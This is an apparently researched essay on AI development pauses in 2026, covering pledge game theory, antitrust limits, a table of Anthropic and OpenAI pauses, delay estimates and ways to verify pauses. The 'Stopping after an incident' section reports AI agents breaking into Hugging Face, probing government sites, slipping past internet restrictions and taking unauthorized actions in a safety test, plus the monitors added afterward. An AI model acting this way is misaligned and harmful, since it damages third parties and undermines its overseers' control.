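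Employees of these companies addressed the government instead. In their July 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the United States to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development, AI Futures Project reported. They did not ask for a slowdown to begin or set a date or capability limit, so no company would have to slow down if the government agreed. According to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which was easier to do because the petition didn't oblige OpenAI to stop anything. Still, Anthropic's condition can't be met without ways to verify a pause, and the signatories wanted the government to help create them.

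### Will some rival always refuse?

Tech Trenches argued in June that Anthropic would never have to keep its pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down. This objection is strong if every rival has to join. If there are six rivals and each is independently 80% likely to slow down, the chance that all of them do is 26%, and it falls to zero if one is certain to refuse.

A rival's refusal to pause may depend on what it expects the others to do. No laboratory paused after the open letter of 2023, and Felstead thought this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In an assurance game, a rival would slow down once it was confident enough that the others would too, so a conditional pledge could help bring about its own condition by raising that confidence.

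A matching pledge can help even in a prisoner's dilemma, where an unconditional promise cannot. In the invented example used earlier, a rival gets 10 if both developers slow, −20 if it slows alone, 12 if it races alone and 0 if both race. Under a matching pledge, the developer races until the rival slows, so the rival gets 0 instead of 12 by racing. If the rival slows first and thinks the developer will follow with probability p, it can expect 10p − 20(1 − p), which is more than the 0 from racing if p is above two-thirds. This only works if the developer can see what the rival is doing. Otherwise the rival could pretend to slow and get 12.

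If both make the same pledge, though, each can wait for the other forever without breaking its word. They need a common starting date, or one of them has to risk going first. Slowing down in stages would reduce that risk. Suppose they divide the slowdown into ten equal steps, and the rival returns to full speed if the developer doesn't match the first step. The rival then risks losing about 2 instead of 20 for a chance to gain the full 10, so going first is worthwhile if p is above about 17%. The developer could still match the early steps and cheat later, but the rival would again lose only about one step's worth if it noticed quickly.

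Developers could also promise to slow down by an amount that depends on how much their rivals slow down. Suppose a developer promises to cut its training by the average of its rivals' cuts. If two of its three rivals cut theirs by 30% and the third refuses, the developer has to cut its own by 20%. Under an all-or-nothing pledge, it wouldn't have to do anything. AI Futures Project proposed a similar approach for governments, in which the United States would tighten its limits if China did and relax them if China sped up.

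Another option is to begin without the rivals most likely to refuse. Amodei proposed starting with companies in democratic countries, and Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that others would struggle to catch up. A small group can safely pause if its lead over other companies is longer than the pause. If an outsider is eight months behind and advances at the group's usual speed, it will still be five months behind after a three-month pause. AI Futures Project added that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the models available to copy or steal would be less advanced.

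This would only partly solve the problem. In an example that it stressed was highly uncertain, AI Futures Project supposed that rushing ahead carried a 75% risk of AI taking over. American safety rules could reduce this to about 40%, which is much lower but still a terrible risk, while keeping the country ahead of China. A purely American pause might also not satisfy Anthropic, which called in its June essay for laboratories in several countries to take part. In October, after Altman had discussed three of the industry's proposals with his staff, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* warned that even agreement among the leading companies is difficult.

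Tech Trenches is therefore right about a pledge that requires every serious competitor to stop completely. A developer that wants others to take its pledge more seriously could name a smaller group of competitors, a starting date and a first step.

### One failed test, several pauses

Developers could also make a dangerous test result at one company the reason for all of them to pause. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme with five steps:

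1. Developers or outside organizations test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, along with developing and releasing similar models. It also restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure from the company, a public announcement or a third party such as a shared auditor. They then stop the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
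4. The developer isolates the failed model, guards it against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Under this scheme, a developer has less reason to hide a failed test. In the earlier calculation, a company that would lose 90 from an unnecessary pause and 10 from ignoring a real danger should declare its model dangerous only if it is more than 90% sure. If its rivals have to stop too, it loses less from an unnecessary pause. If that loss falls from 90 to 10, the company should declare the model dangerous once it is more than 50% sure.

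A company that is behind might even welcome a failed test, because the leaders would have to stop too. That would give the company a reason to exaggerate the danger, so someone else should run the tests. Alaga and Schuett also left open how dangerous a model has to be to fail and how similar another developer's model has to be for that developer to pause too. A rival that wanted to continue would probably claim that its model was different.

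### Punishing those who break their word

These promises would be more believable if breaking one carried a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines how this might work in a simulated race. Two players compete for a large prize, which they share if they finish together. A player that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves at speed 1. A player that skips them moves at a higher speed, s, but with probability r it suffers a disaster and loses everything.

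If we ignore the small gains and losses along the way, we can say that two careful players each earn 1 per round. Two reckless players each earn s(1 − r), because they finish s times as fast but lose the prize with probability r. A reckless player facing a careful one can win the whole prize, so it earns 2s(1 − r), while the careful one earns nothing.

Suppose that s is 1.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Two careful players earn 1 each, and two reckless ones earn only 0.75. But a player can earn 1.5 by being reckless while the other is careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Players in the simulation tend to copy whoever is doing better, which leads most of them to become reckless. In general, they do this even though they would be better off if everyone were careful when

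1 − 1/s < r < 1 − 1/(3s)

or between about 33% and 78% in this example. Above 67%, the payoffs make it an assurance game, because recklessness no longer pays against a careful opponent.

Han and colleagues then let players agree beforehand to be careful. The agreement takes effect only if both accept, and a player that refuses can race without punishment. If a player accepts and then cheats, the other player or an outside institution can slow it down, but a player that punishes the cheater also slows itself down.

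In the dilemma zone, these agreements made players much safer than punishment without agreements did. One reason is that many of the careful players are careful only when they have an agreement, so a player can't take advantage of them by refusing one. A player can still exploit them by accepting an agreement and then cheating, but it risks punishment. Voluntary agreements also worked better when the risk was low. Both players then gain by moving fast, and punishing all risk-taking slows them down, whereas they are free to refuse an agreement.

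That last finding doesn't transfer well to frontier AI. In the model, players can tell when someone has cheated, and a disaster hurts only the reckless player. A real catastrophe could also hurt rivals and the public, so a gamble that looks worthwhile to two companies could be bad for everyone else. The finding is more useful for understanding what Anthropic's June statement lacked, since a company that only says what it expects to do can change its mind without penalty.

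### Can competitors legally agree to pause?

Penalties and inspections would make an agreement stronger, but they would also make it riskier under American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead warned that a joint pause could be one of these, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

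The danger depends on why each developer pauses. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests how risky each would be:

| Why a developer pauses | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| It decides to by itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| It has agreed with its competitors to pause | High, because a court might treat this as an illegal limit on output |
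| It has a contract with an auditor that competitors also use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires it to | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

A court might not accept safety as a defense in an antitrust case. The Supreme Court rejected that defense from an association of engineers, which had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thought that judges might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause triggered by a dangerous test result, since an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no say in the matter. But even a company that expected to win might not want to spend years in court and risk paying three times the damages. State attorneys general could also sue even if federal officials decided not to.

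Altman wrote in September that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws to start reassuring the public. That is true of safety cases and outside auditors, which a company can adopt alone, but less clearly true of the common limits that Pachocki proposed two months later. If OpenAI and its competitors committed to one another not to train models beyond a certain level, their agreement would be close to the kind Felstead considered most dangerous. Amodei, despite his own doubts about what the law allows, wanted companies to start setting standards together while lawmakers worked on regulation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

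The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could reduce the risk by explaining when they would weigh a pause's benefits instead of treating it as automatically illegal. They had already opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors when Felstead wrote in June. But guidance would not stop states or private parties from suing. Felstead thought the cleanest solution was for Congress to require developers to stop at certain capability levels, but also the least likely to happen soon. Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may have improved the chances of such a law, although Trump still opposed broad restrictions on AI development, according to do Rosario. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further and permanently ban superintelligent AI, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

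## What did developers give up in the pauses of 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held back some of their work at least seven times. Neither company stopped developing AI altogether, and most of these pauses affected one model or one kind of training.

| When | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | When the public learned of it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's general release of Mythos | Selected partners' access and work on other models | Its hacking abilities | During, in April | Ended in June |
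| August, two weeks or more | Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning | Other work and existing products | The attack on Hugging Face and misalignment in new models | During, on 18 August | Ended by 28 August |
| August, several weeks | Anthropic's training in higher-risk environments | Other training and existing products | Two incidents involving its models | Afterward, on 31 August | Apparently over |
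| From late September, no set length | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions | Within days | Restart date unclear |
| From 28 September, no set length | OpenAI's planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Access to earlier models | Unauthorized behavior | Before the planned release | Later plans unclear |
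| November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and existing products | Security and alignment | Before, in October, with more detail on 30 November | Still delayed |
| Autumn, no set length | Anthropic's general release of some new models | Training and other releases | Filters against misuse needed work | During, by 30 November | Still on hold at the end of November |

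### Withholding a finished model

Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. His clearest example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back for four months. In October he said the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. He also cited the delay that autumn when a critic, Nathan Calvin, challenged the company's record. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot through the choices Amodei listed, but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

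ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doesn't count release delays as pacing, because a developer can still use a withheld model to help build the next one. But such delays may slow down companies that learn from the leaders. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them so closely. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from.

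It is harder to estimate what OpenAI lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The company halted the rollout after its researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorized behavior, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had begun rolling out GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, as AFP reported, so it still had a new product to sell. It may also be able to recover some of what it spent on the shelved model by training it further.

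Anthropic also had plenty to sell when it held back some newer models in the autumn. Tech Trenches pointed out that the company released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### Stopping after an incident

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents broke into Hugging Face (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Altman presented the pause as keeping a promise. "We always said we would take action," he wrote, if the company felt that its models' capabilities were getting ahead of safety and alignment. Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

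OpenAI paused again in September. According to the Press Trust of India, it did so after an agent in a training run slipped past its internet restrictions on the 20th and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government sites. OpenAI ended that training run and paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards. By 30 November it was describing the pause in the past tense, which suggests it had ended but doesn't show when.

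On 14 August, according to Axios, Anthropic said it wouldn't have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, after two incidents came to light in late July. In one of them, Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. If the pause had lasted at least three weeks when Anthropic disclosed it, it began by 10 August, so some training was already stopped when Anthropic made the first statement. The two statements can both be true, because the pause covered only Anthropic's riskier training environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice.

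Both companies made changes that could prevent similar incidents. Nolan reported that OpenAI had added monitoring tools meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and stop the model automatically if nobody resolved the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that stops apparent attempts to escape a test, and blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

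But these pauses are weak evidence that either company would stop without an incident to prompt it. A developer whose agents have just attacked another company has selfish reasons to halt training, since a second attack could bring lawsuits or drive away customers. It may also need to reassure its own staff. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company hadn't paused.

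Suppose a sincere developer would pause after such an incident 90% of the time, and an insincere one 75% of the time. A rival that was 75% sure the developer was sincere should become about 78% sure if the developer pauses, but only about 55% sure if it keeps training. So a developer gains little trust by pausing after an incident, but can lose a lot by refusing to.

Some people close to the companies wanted them to act earlier. Roon, a pseudonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, wrote, "Next time let's do it proactively." Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

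### The November delay

By its own account, Anthropic acted proactively when it delayed pretraining its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduced the announcement. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. It therefore delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

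The break-ins that KTVU listed that summer and autumn are consistent with his claim that no incident prompted the delay. In each, an AI system got into someone else's computers or tried to, whereas Anthropic was mostly worried about people stealing its model. But the incidents had increased the pressure on every developer to be careful, so they may have had some influence on the decision.

The announced dates leave the length of the delay open. Anthropic could move a run from November 1 to January 31, a delay of 13 weeks, or from November 30 to January 1, a delay of less than five. The words "at least six weeks" rule out the shortest of these delays. Anthropic also set the new standard itself, so it will decide whether to use its right to extend the delay beyond January.

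Anthropic continued smaller-scale work during the delay. This will recover some of the lost time but far from all of it, according to a footnote to the essay described in Profil's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian report. For example, researchers might use small experiments to find a more efficient way to train the large model. If they make a 13-week pretraining run 15% faster, it will finish about four weeks late instead of six.

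Anthropic also took some people off the work of making its models more capable. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the more than 100 people Anthropic was now adding to this work included some senior technical leaders. About 150 product engineers had moved to security work in a separate effort that began in April.

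These transfers could be a bigger sacrifice than the delay. If 100 engineers go back to their old jobs after six weeks, Anthropic will have moved about 12 person-years of work from capabilities to safety, compared with 100 if they stay for a year. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, made a similar point, writing that "this isn't just a delay".

In return, by its own account, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei described this as representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The company also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began replacing outside software with its own. It could have done much of this without delaying pretraining. But a thief can copy a model's weights during training, so protecting them from the start requires securing the cluster first.

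The delay was a sacrifice only if Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November. Archimedes, another commenter, wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the winter on later stages of their training anyway. Jacob Young replied that someone would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's prospectus is also evidence that it delayed something. But neither point shows how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have needed anyway.

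### The 14-day waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day ban on using a new model for capabilities research applies to each model that "advances the frontier", according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Tech Trenches noted that the rule exempts alignment, security and safety work. Anthropic can also keep using older models for capabilities research.

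Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He recommended that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describes the difference between the two waits as a sign of the pressure that competitors and investors put on AI companies. Amodei argues that even a short wait stops a new model from immediately being used to develop its successor.

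How much Anthropic gives up depends on what it would have done in those two weeks anyway. If it would have spent ten days testing a new model before giving it to capability researchers, the rule adds four days. How much it gives up also depends on which models it thinks advance the frontier. Anthropic could make a series of small improvements without starting a new waiting period, unless it counted each one as an advance.

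### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, used a computer model to estimate how much these measures would slow progress. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout "takeoff", the period in which AI increasingly speeds up its own development, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

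The six-week delay has a smaller effect partly because it happens only once and covers only pretraining, so other research can continue. Losing two to three days out of 42 means Anthropic keeps about 93% to 95% of its normal progress.

The waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so each one starts helping with research later. Suppose Anthropic's current model lets its researchers work twice as fast as they would unaided, and a new one would let them work 2.5 times as fast. In a 14-day wait, they do the equivalent of 28 days of unaided work instead of 35. They then need slightly less than three days with the new model to make up the difference. One wait therefore sets research back by about as much as the AI Futures Project estimates for the whole pretraining delay, but five waits set it back by two weeks.

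If a new model doubled the speed of research instead, a single wait would delay research by seven days. The delay therefore grows as each model becomes more useful for building the next, and would be small for a company whose new models hardly helped its researchers.

These estimates are very uncertain. In the simple example above, a single wait sets a developer back less than a day if a new model speeds up research by 5%, and almost five days if it speeds it up by 50%. Even the present speed is hard to measure. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Tech Trenches. Nobody has yet seen AI research become fully automated, so forecasters can't check their models against a real case.

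Lifland himself thought the model slightly underestimated the effect of the pretraining delay. He also estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Those figures are medians from wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. On these estimates, Anthropic's 14 days would delay automation by roughly a quarter as much as Amodei's proposed law would, and only if the company made its experiment a lasting rule.

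The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible and thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, so it would probably find any measure lasting a few weeks inadequate. But it gave Anthropic some credit, calling its waiting period "non-negligible" and valuable as practice.

### Can six weeks be "very substantial"?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are so closely matched. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, six weeks would be almost half its lead. He also said that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would be about 12% to 23% of such a lead.

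Amodei's claim can be true even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only a few days, because he was talking about Anthropic's position relative to its rivals. Suppose Anthropic had planned to release its next model on 1 May, and a rival plans to release an equally good one on 1 June. If the delay pushes Anthropic's release to 12 June, the company goes from a month ahead to 11 days behind. Some customers may choose the rival in the meantime and never come back. But if Anthropic's researchers keep making progress during the delay, its best model at the end of the year could be only a few days behind where it would have been.

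The two claims are in tension, however, because the more useful research Anthropic does during the delay, the better its next model will be and the fewer customers it will lose. Amodei concedes some of this in his footnote. METR's finding implies that if Anthropic had halted all its work for six weeks, it would have lost about as much progress as in a 12-week halt a year earlier. But it halted only one stage of training, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it lost far less.

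Anthropic also gave up less because of when the delay happened. RogerDearnaley noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about the same amount that autumn. If both companies lost six weeks, the gap between them stayed about the same. Anthropic did give up the chance to gain ground while OpenAI was delayed, and it could still lose ground to Google and others. Most of the lost sales would come in 2027, when customers would otherwise have had the new model. Investors seemed untroubled, since Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement.

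Anthropic will give up much more per week if it extends the delay beyond January while OpenAI is training at full speed.

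## Who can check or enforce a promise to pause?

Anthropic will decide in January whether to extend its pretraining delay, and most people have only the company's word that the delay exists. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see when pretraining began, so the company's own documents are the only source for both dates. A few outside evaluators can see more, but they work under terms the companies helped set.

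### What would prove a pause

An inspector who wanted to confirm Anthropic's promises of November would need several kinds of evidence, almost all of it inside the company:

| What the inspector wants to know | What would settle it | Who can see it now |
|---|---|---|
| Was the run really due to start in November? | Plans and chip reservations dated before the decision to delay | Anthropic and anyone it shows |
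| Has it started? | Records of the jobs on its training clusters | Anthropic, and in part the companies that host its chips |
| Are the chips doing the same work under another name? | Records of what each group of chips computes | Anthropic |
| Is the smaller-scale research really small? | The size and purpose of each experiment | Anthropic |
| Does a new model stay out of capabilities research for 14 days? | A log of every job that used it | Anthropic |

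The most important thing to verify is when the company originally planned to start the training run, because it can present a start date it had always planned as a delay. Good evidence would be a document from before the company had any reason to exaggerate the delay, such as a contract signed in the summer that reserves chips from 1 November.

It can be hard to say when a training run starts. Developers usually try out a training recipe on small models before using it on a large one, and a trial that keeps growing eventually becomes the full run. Inspectors would need an agreed limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for any one model during the pause.

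Satellite images are of limited help in checking whether a company has paused training. Epoch AI, a research group, uses them along with building permits to estimate how much power large data centers can draw. But a company that pauses training will probably use the same chips to serve customers, so the building will look just as busy. The companies that host the chips can see more, including how heavily a cluster is working and how much its chips communicate. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, so one of its rivals may have better evidence of whether it has paused than any regulator does, though the rival's contract with Anthropic presumably limits how it can use that evidence.

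The 14-day rule is the hardest to check. Because it exempts safety work, an inspector would have to know why someone used the model as well as when. If an engineer asks the model to fix a bug in software that both the alignment and pretraining teams use, the request could reasonably be classed as safety work or not. Tech Trenches noted that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge what counts as safety work but doesn't say that anyone checks the 14 days, logs the jobs or publishes the log.

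### Outsiders with badges

Amodei's plan for getting around this secrecy was to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. In September he called them the "key step" for making any pacing commitment verifiable. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reported that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. With that access, an evaluator could answer most of the questions in the table by reading job records and talking to engineers.

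Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank supervisor works for the government and has a legal right to inspect the bank's records, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators and can decline to invite them back. Evaluators who want to return therefore have some reason to soften their criticism. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Los Angeles Times that independent auditors would remain a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move until the companies' commitments were firm and public.

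By November both companies had begun. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was already working with embedded evaluators and linked to a company update about them. The best evidence of what outsiders can learn there is METR's review of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, which Tech Trenches described in some detail. METR worked inside the company from 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, to 29 October. It attributed around 80% of the recent speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

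A review like this could help verify a slowdown by giving outsiders a baseline. If METR repeated the review in a year and found much slower progress, that would be real evidence of a slowdown. But the measurement is too rough to detect a modest change. If Anthropic cut its pace by a quarter, from 2 times its earlier pace to 1.5 times, the new figure would still be within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR also found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about material they can't see.

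The dates also limit what the review can show about the November delay. METR's staff were there when Anthropic told investors it had recently decided on a delay, so they may have seen the original plan. But they left before the month when pretraining was supposed to start, so they could not have seen whether the company followed the new one.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, set out the terms. Depending on what each assessment needs, the evaluators can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. It will test four claims:

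- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests don't bring out such behavior.
- Models have not tried it during internal use.
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

None of these is about whether OpenAI stopped or restarted training when it said it did. Goodfire is the most likely to notice if it didn't, since its main job is to help monitor and debug training runs.

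Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't demand a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. The rule for what employees say is stricter. If an engineer told Apollo that a run had restarted two weeks before the announced date, Apollo couldn't publish that on the engineer's word alone. OpenAI would have to confirm it formally, or Apollo would have to establish it independently, perhaps from the job records. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, though readers might not learn what was missing.

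Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily and thought it had picked four good organizations. But he said the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised, and he reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable. I think he is right about the gap, because a visitor on a four-month assignment sees what the assignment requires and misses what an employee, who stays indefinitely, learns by accident in meetings about something else.

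Mowshowitz has made the same complaint about the labs in general, but he gave them a fairly sympathetic motive. Even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes full access expensive and annoying. METR, for example, now has people studying both OpenAI and Anthropic, and each company would prefer that the other not learn its methods. Security is another plausible reason to limit access. Anthropic delayed pretraining largely to make its model harder to steal, and it would have to secure every extra laptop with access to the model.

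These are better reasons for limiting a study of alignment than for limiting a check on a pause. An evaluator has to look closely at the training to judge whether it rewards deception. To confirm a pause, the evaluator needs to answer a question like "did any job larger than this run between these dates?", and could publish just a yes or no. A company that refused even that would have trouble citing trade secrets as the reason.

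### Asking the chips instead

In principle, hardware could make it possible to check a promise to pause with much less need for trust. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that governments could combine to check on one another. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, such as by protecting whistleblowers. Governments that would not let a rival's inspectors read their code might accept a device that reports only whether a large training run is under way.

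Yonadav Shavit's earlier paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are working on. An inspector would pick some chips at random, and the developer would have to produce training records that reproduced those chips' fingerprints.

The inspector wouldn't have to check many. If a fraction f of the records come from a forbidden run and the inspector examines n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

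1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of a company's records came from a forbidden run, checking 60 records at random would catch it about 95% of the time. If only 0.5% did, the same check would catch it 26% of the time. But a run confined to 5% of the company's chips would take about 20 times as long as one using all of them, so six weeks of pretraining would become more than two years. An inspector can therefore miss quite a lot and still stop anyone from secretly pretraining a frontier model.

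This works only if the inspector knows about all the chips and nobody can tamper with the records. It also works better for some kinds of pause than others. Pretraining has a distinctive pattern because thousands of chips exchange data constantly, but in reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing attempts at tasks, which looks a lot like answering customers. A device that counted operations would not help with Anthropic's 14-day rule, which depends on what people are using the model for.

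The bigger problem is that most of this doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues concluded that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. In July 2026 the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" were still asking the government to support developing them. The most practical progress has been on the simpler problem of locating chips, which doesn't show whether they are being used to train a model. In December 2025 it emerged that Nvidia had built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. The Chip Security bill, one of three that Mowshowitz lists among Amodei's requests to Congress, is meant to track exported chips in a similar way.

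### What California can punish

If outsiders found that a company had lied about a pause, California's SB 53 would be the most obvious law to use. It took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk.

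The law also forbids developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also forbidden from making one about whether they are following their frameworks. Both rules exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

California law can punish a developer for lying about a promise to pause, but leaves it fairly free to withdraw the promise. If a developer said it had delayed training to protect its weights from theft, but had never planned to train any earlier, the state's attorney general could argue that this was a false statement about managing catastrophic risk, even if the developer's framework didn't mention delays. A developer would also break its duty to follow its framework if the framework said it would stop at a certain threshold and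 it carried on. But if it rewrote the framework before reaching the threshold, it would only have to publish the new version within 30 days and give its reasons. Anthropic did essentially that with its voluntary policy in February 2026.

The attorney general would first have to learn about the lie. SB 53 helps by protecting some whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. The person most likely to know that a training run had started early might be an engineer who keeps the cluster working, and who might not be covered.

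The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026), Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, which works out to about $1 million every 16 minutes. The embarrassment of losing such a case would presumably worry the company far more than the fine, so the law is useful mainly because it makes breaking a promise more damaging to a developer's reputation.

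### New York and Europe

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, adds somewhat more supervision. Large developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the state can fine them up to $3 million for repeat violations, including false statements. The act also creates an office to oversee developers. The office will be part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, so Amodei's comparison may become a little more accurate. But lawmakers dropped a provision that would have come much closer to a legal duty to hold back, by forbidding a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

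The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to such a duty. A company that signs it agrees to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. As with the Seoul commitments of 2024, each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. Unlike those commitments, the code requires each company to send its framework and its reports on individual models to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions.

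Signing the code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Under the act, the European Commission can demand information, restrict a model or order it off the European market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would be about $490 million.

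The AI Act may also give a regulator some of the evidence that outsiders lack. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will exceed 10²⁵ operations. It may know this from its plans before training is finished. A notification sent in October about a run planned for November would be good evidence of the original schedule, but the public would not have that evidence unless the Commission disclosed it.

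### One framework for the law, another for everyone else

In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy SB 53. It said it would keep the RSP as a voluntary policy that could go further than the law required. Nathan Calvin, a critic whose charges against the company Mowshowitz discussed, called the compliance framework weaker than the RSP and said it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment. That omission is awkward because several of Anthropic's promises are about how it uses new models internally.

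Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Anthropic would, if necessary, submit one version to comply with the law and keep a different one "for real". He also said he didn't know how to specify a risk report that would be hard for xAI, Meta or Anthropic to game.

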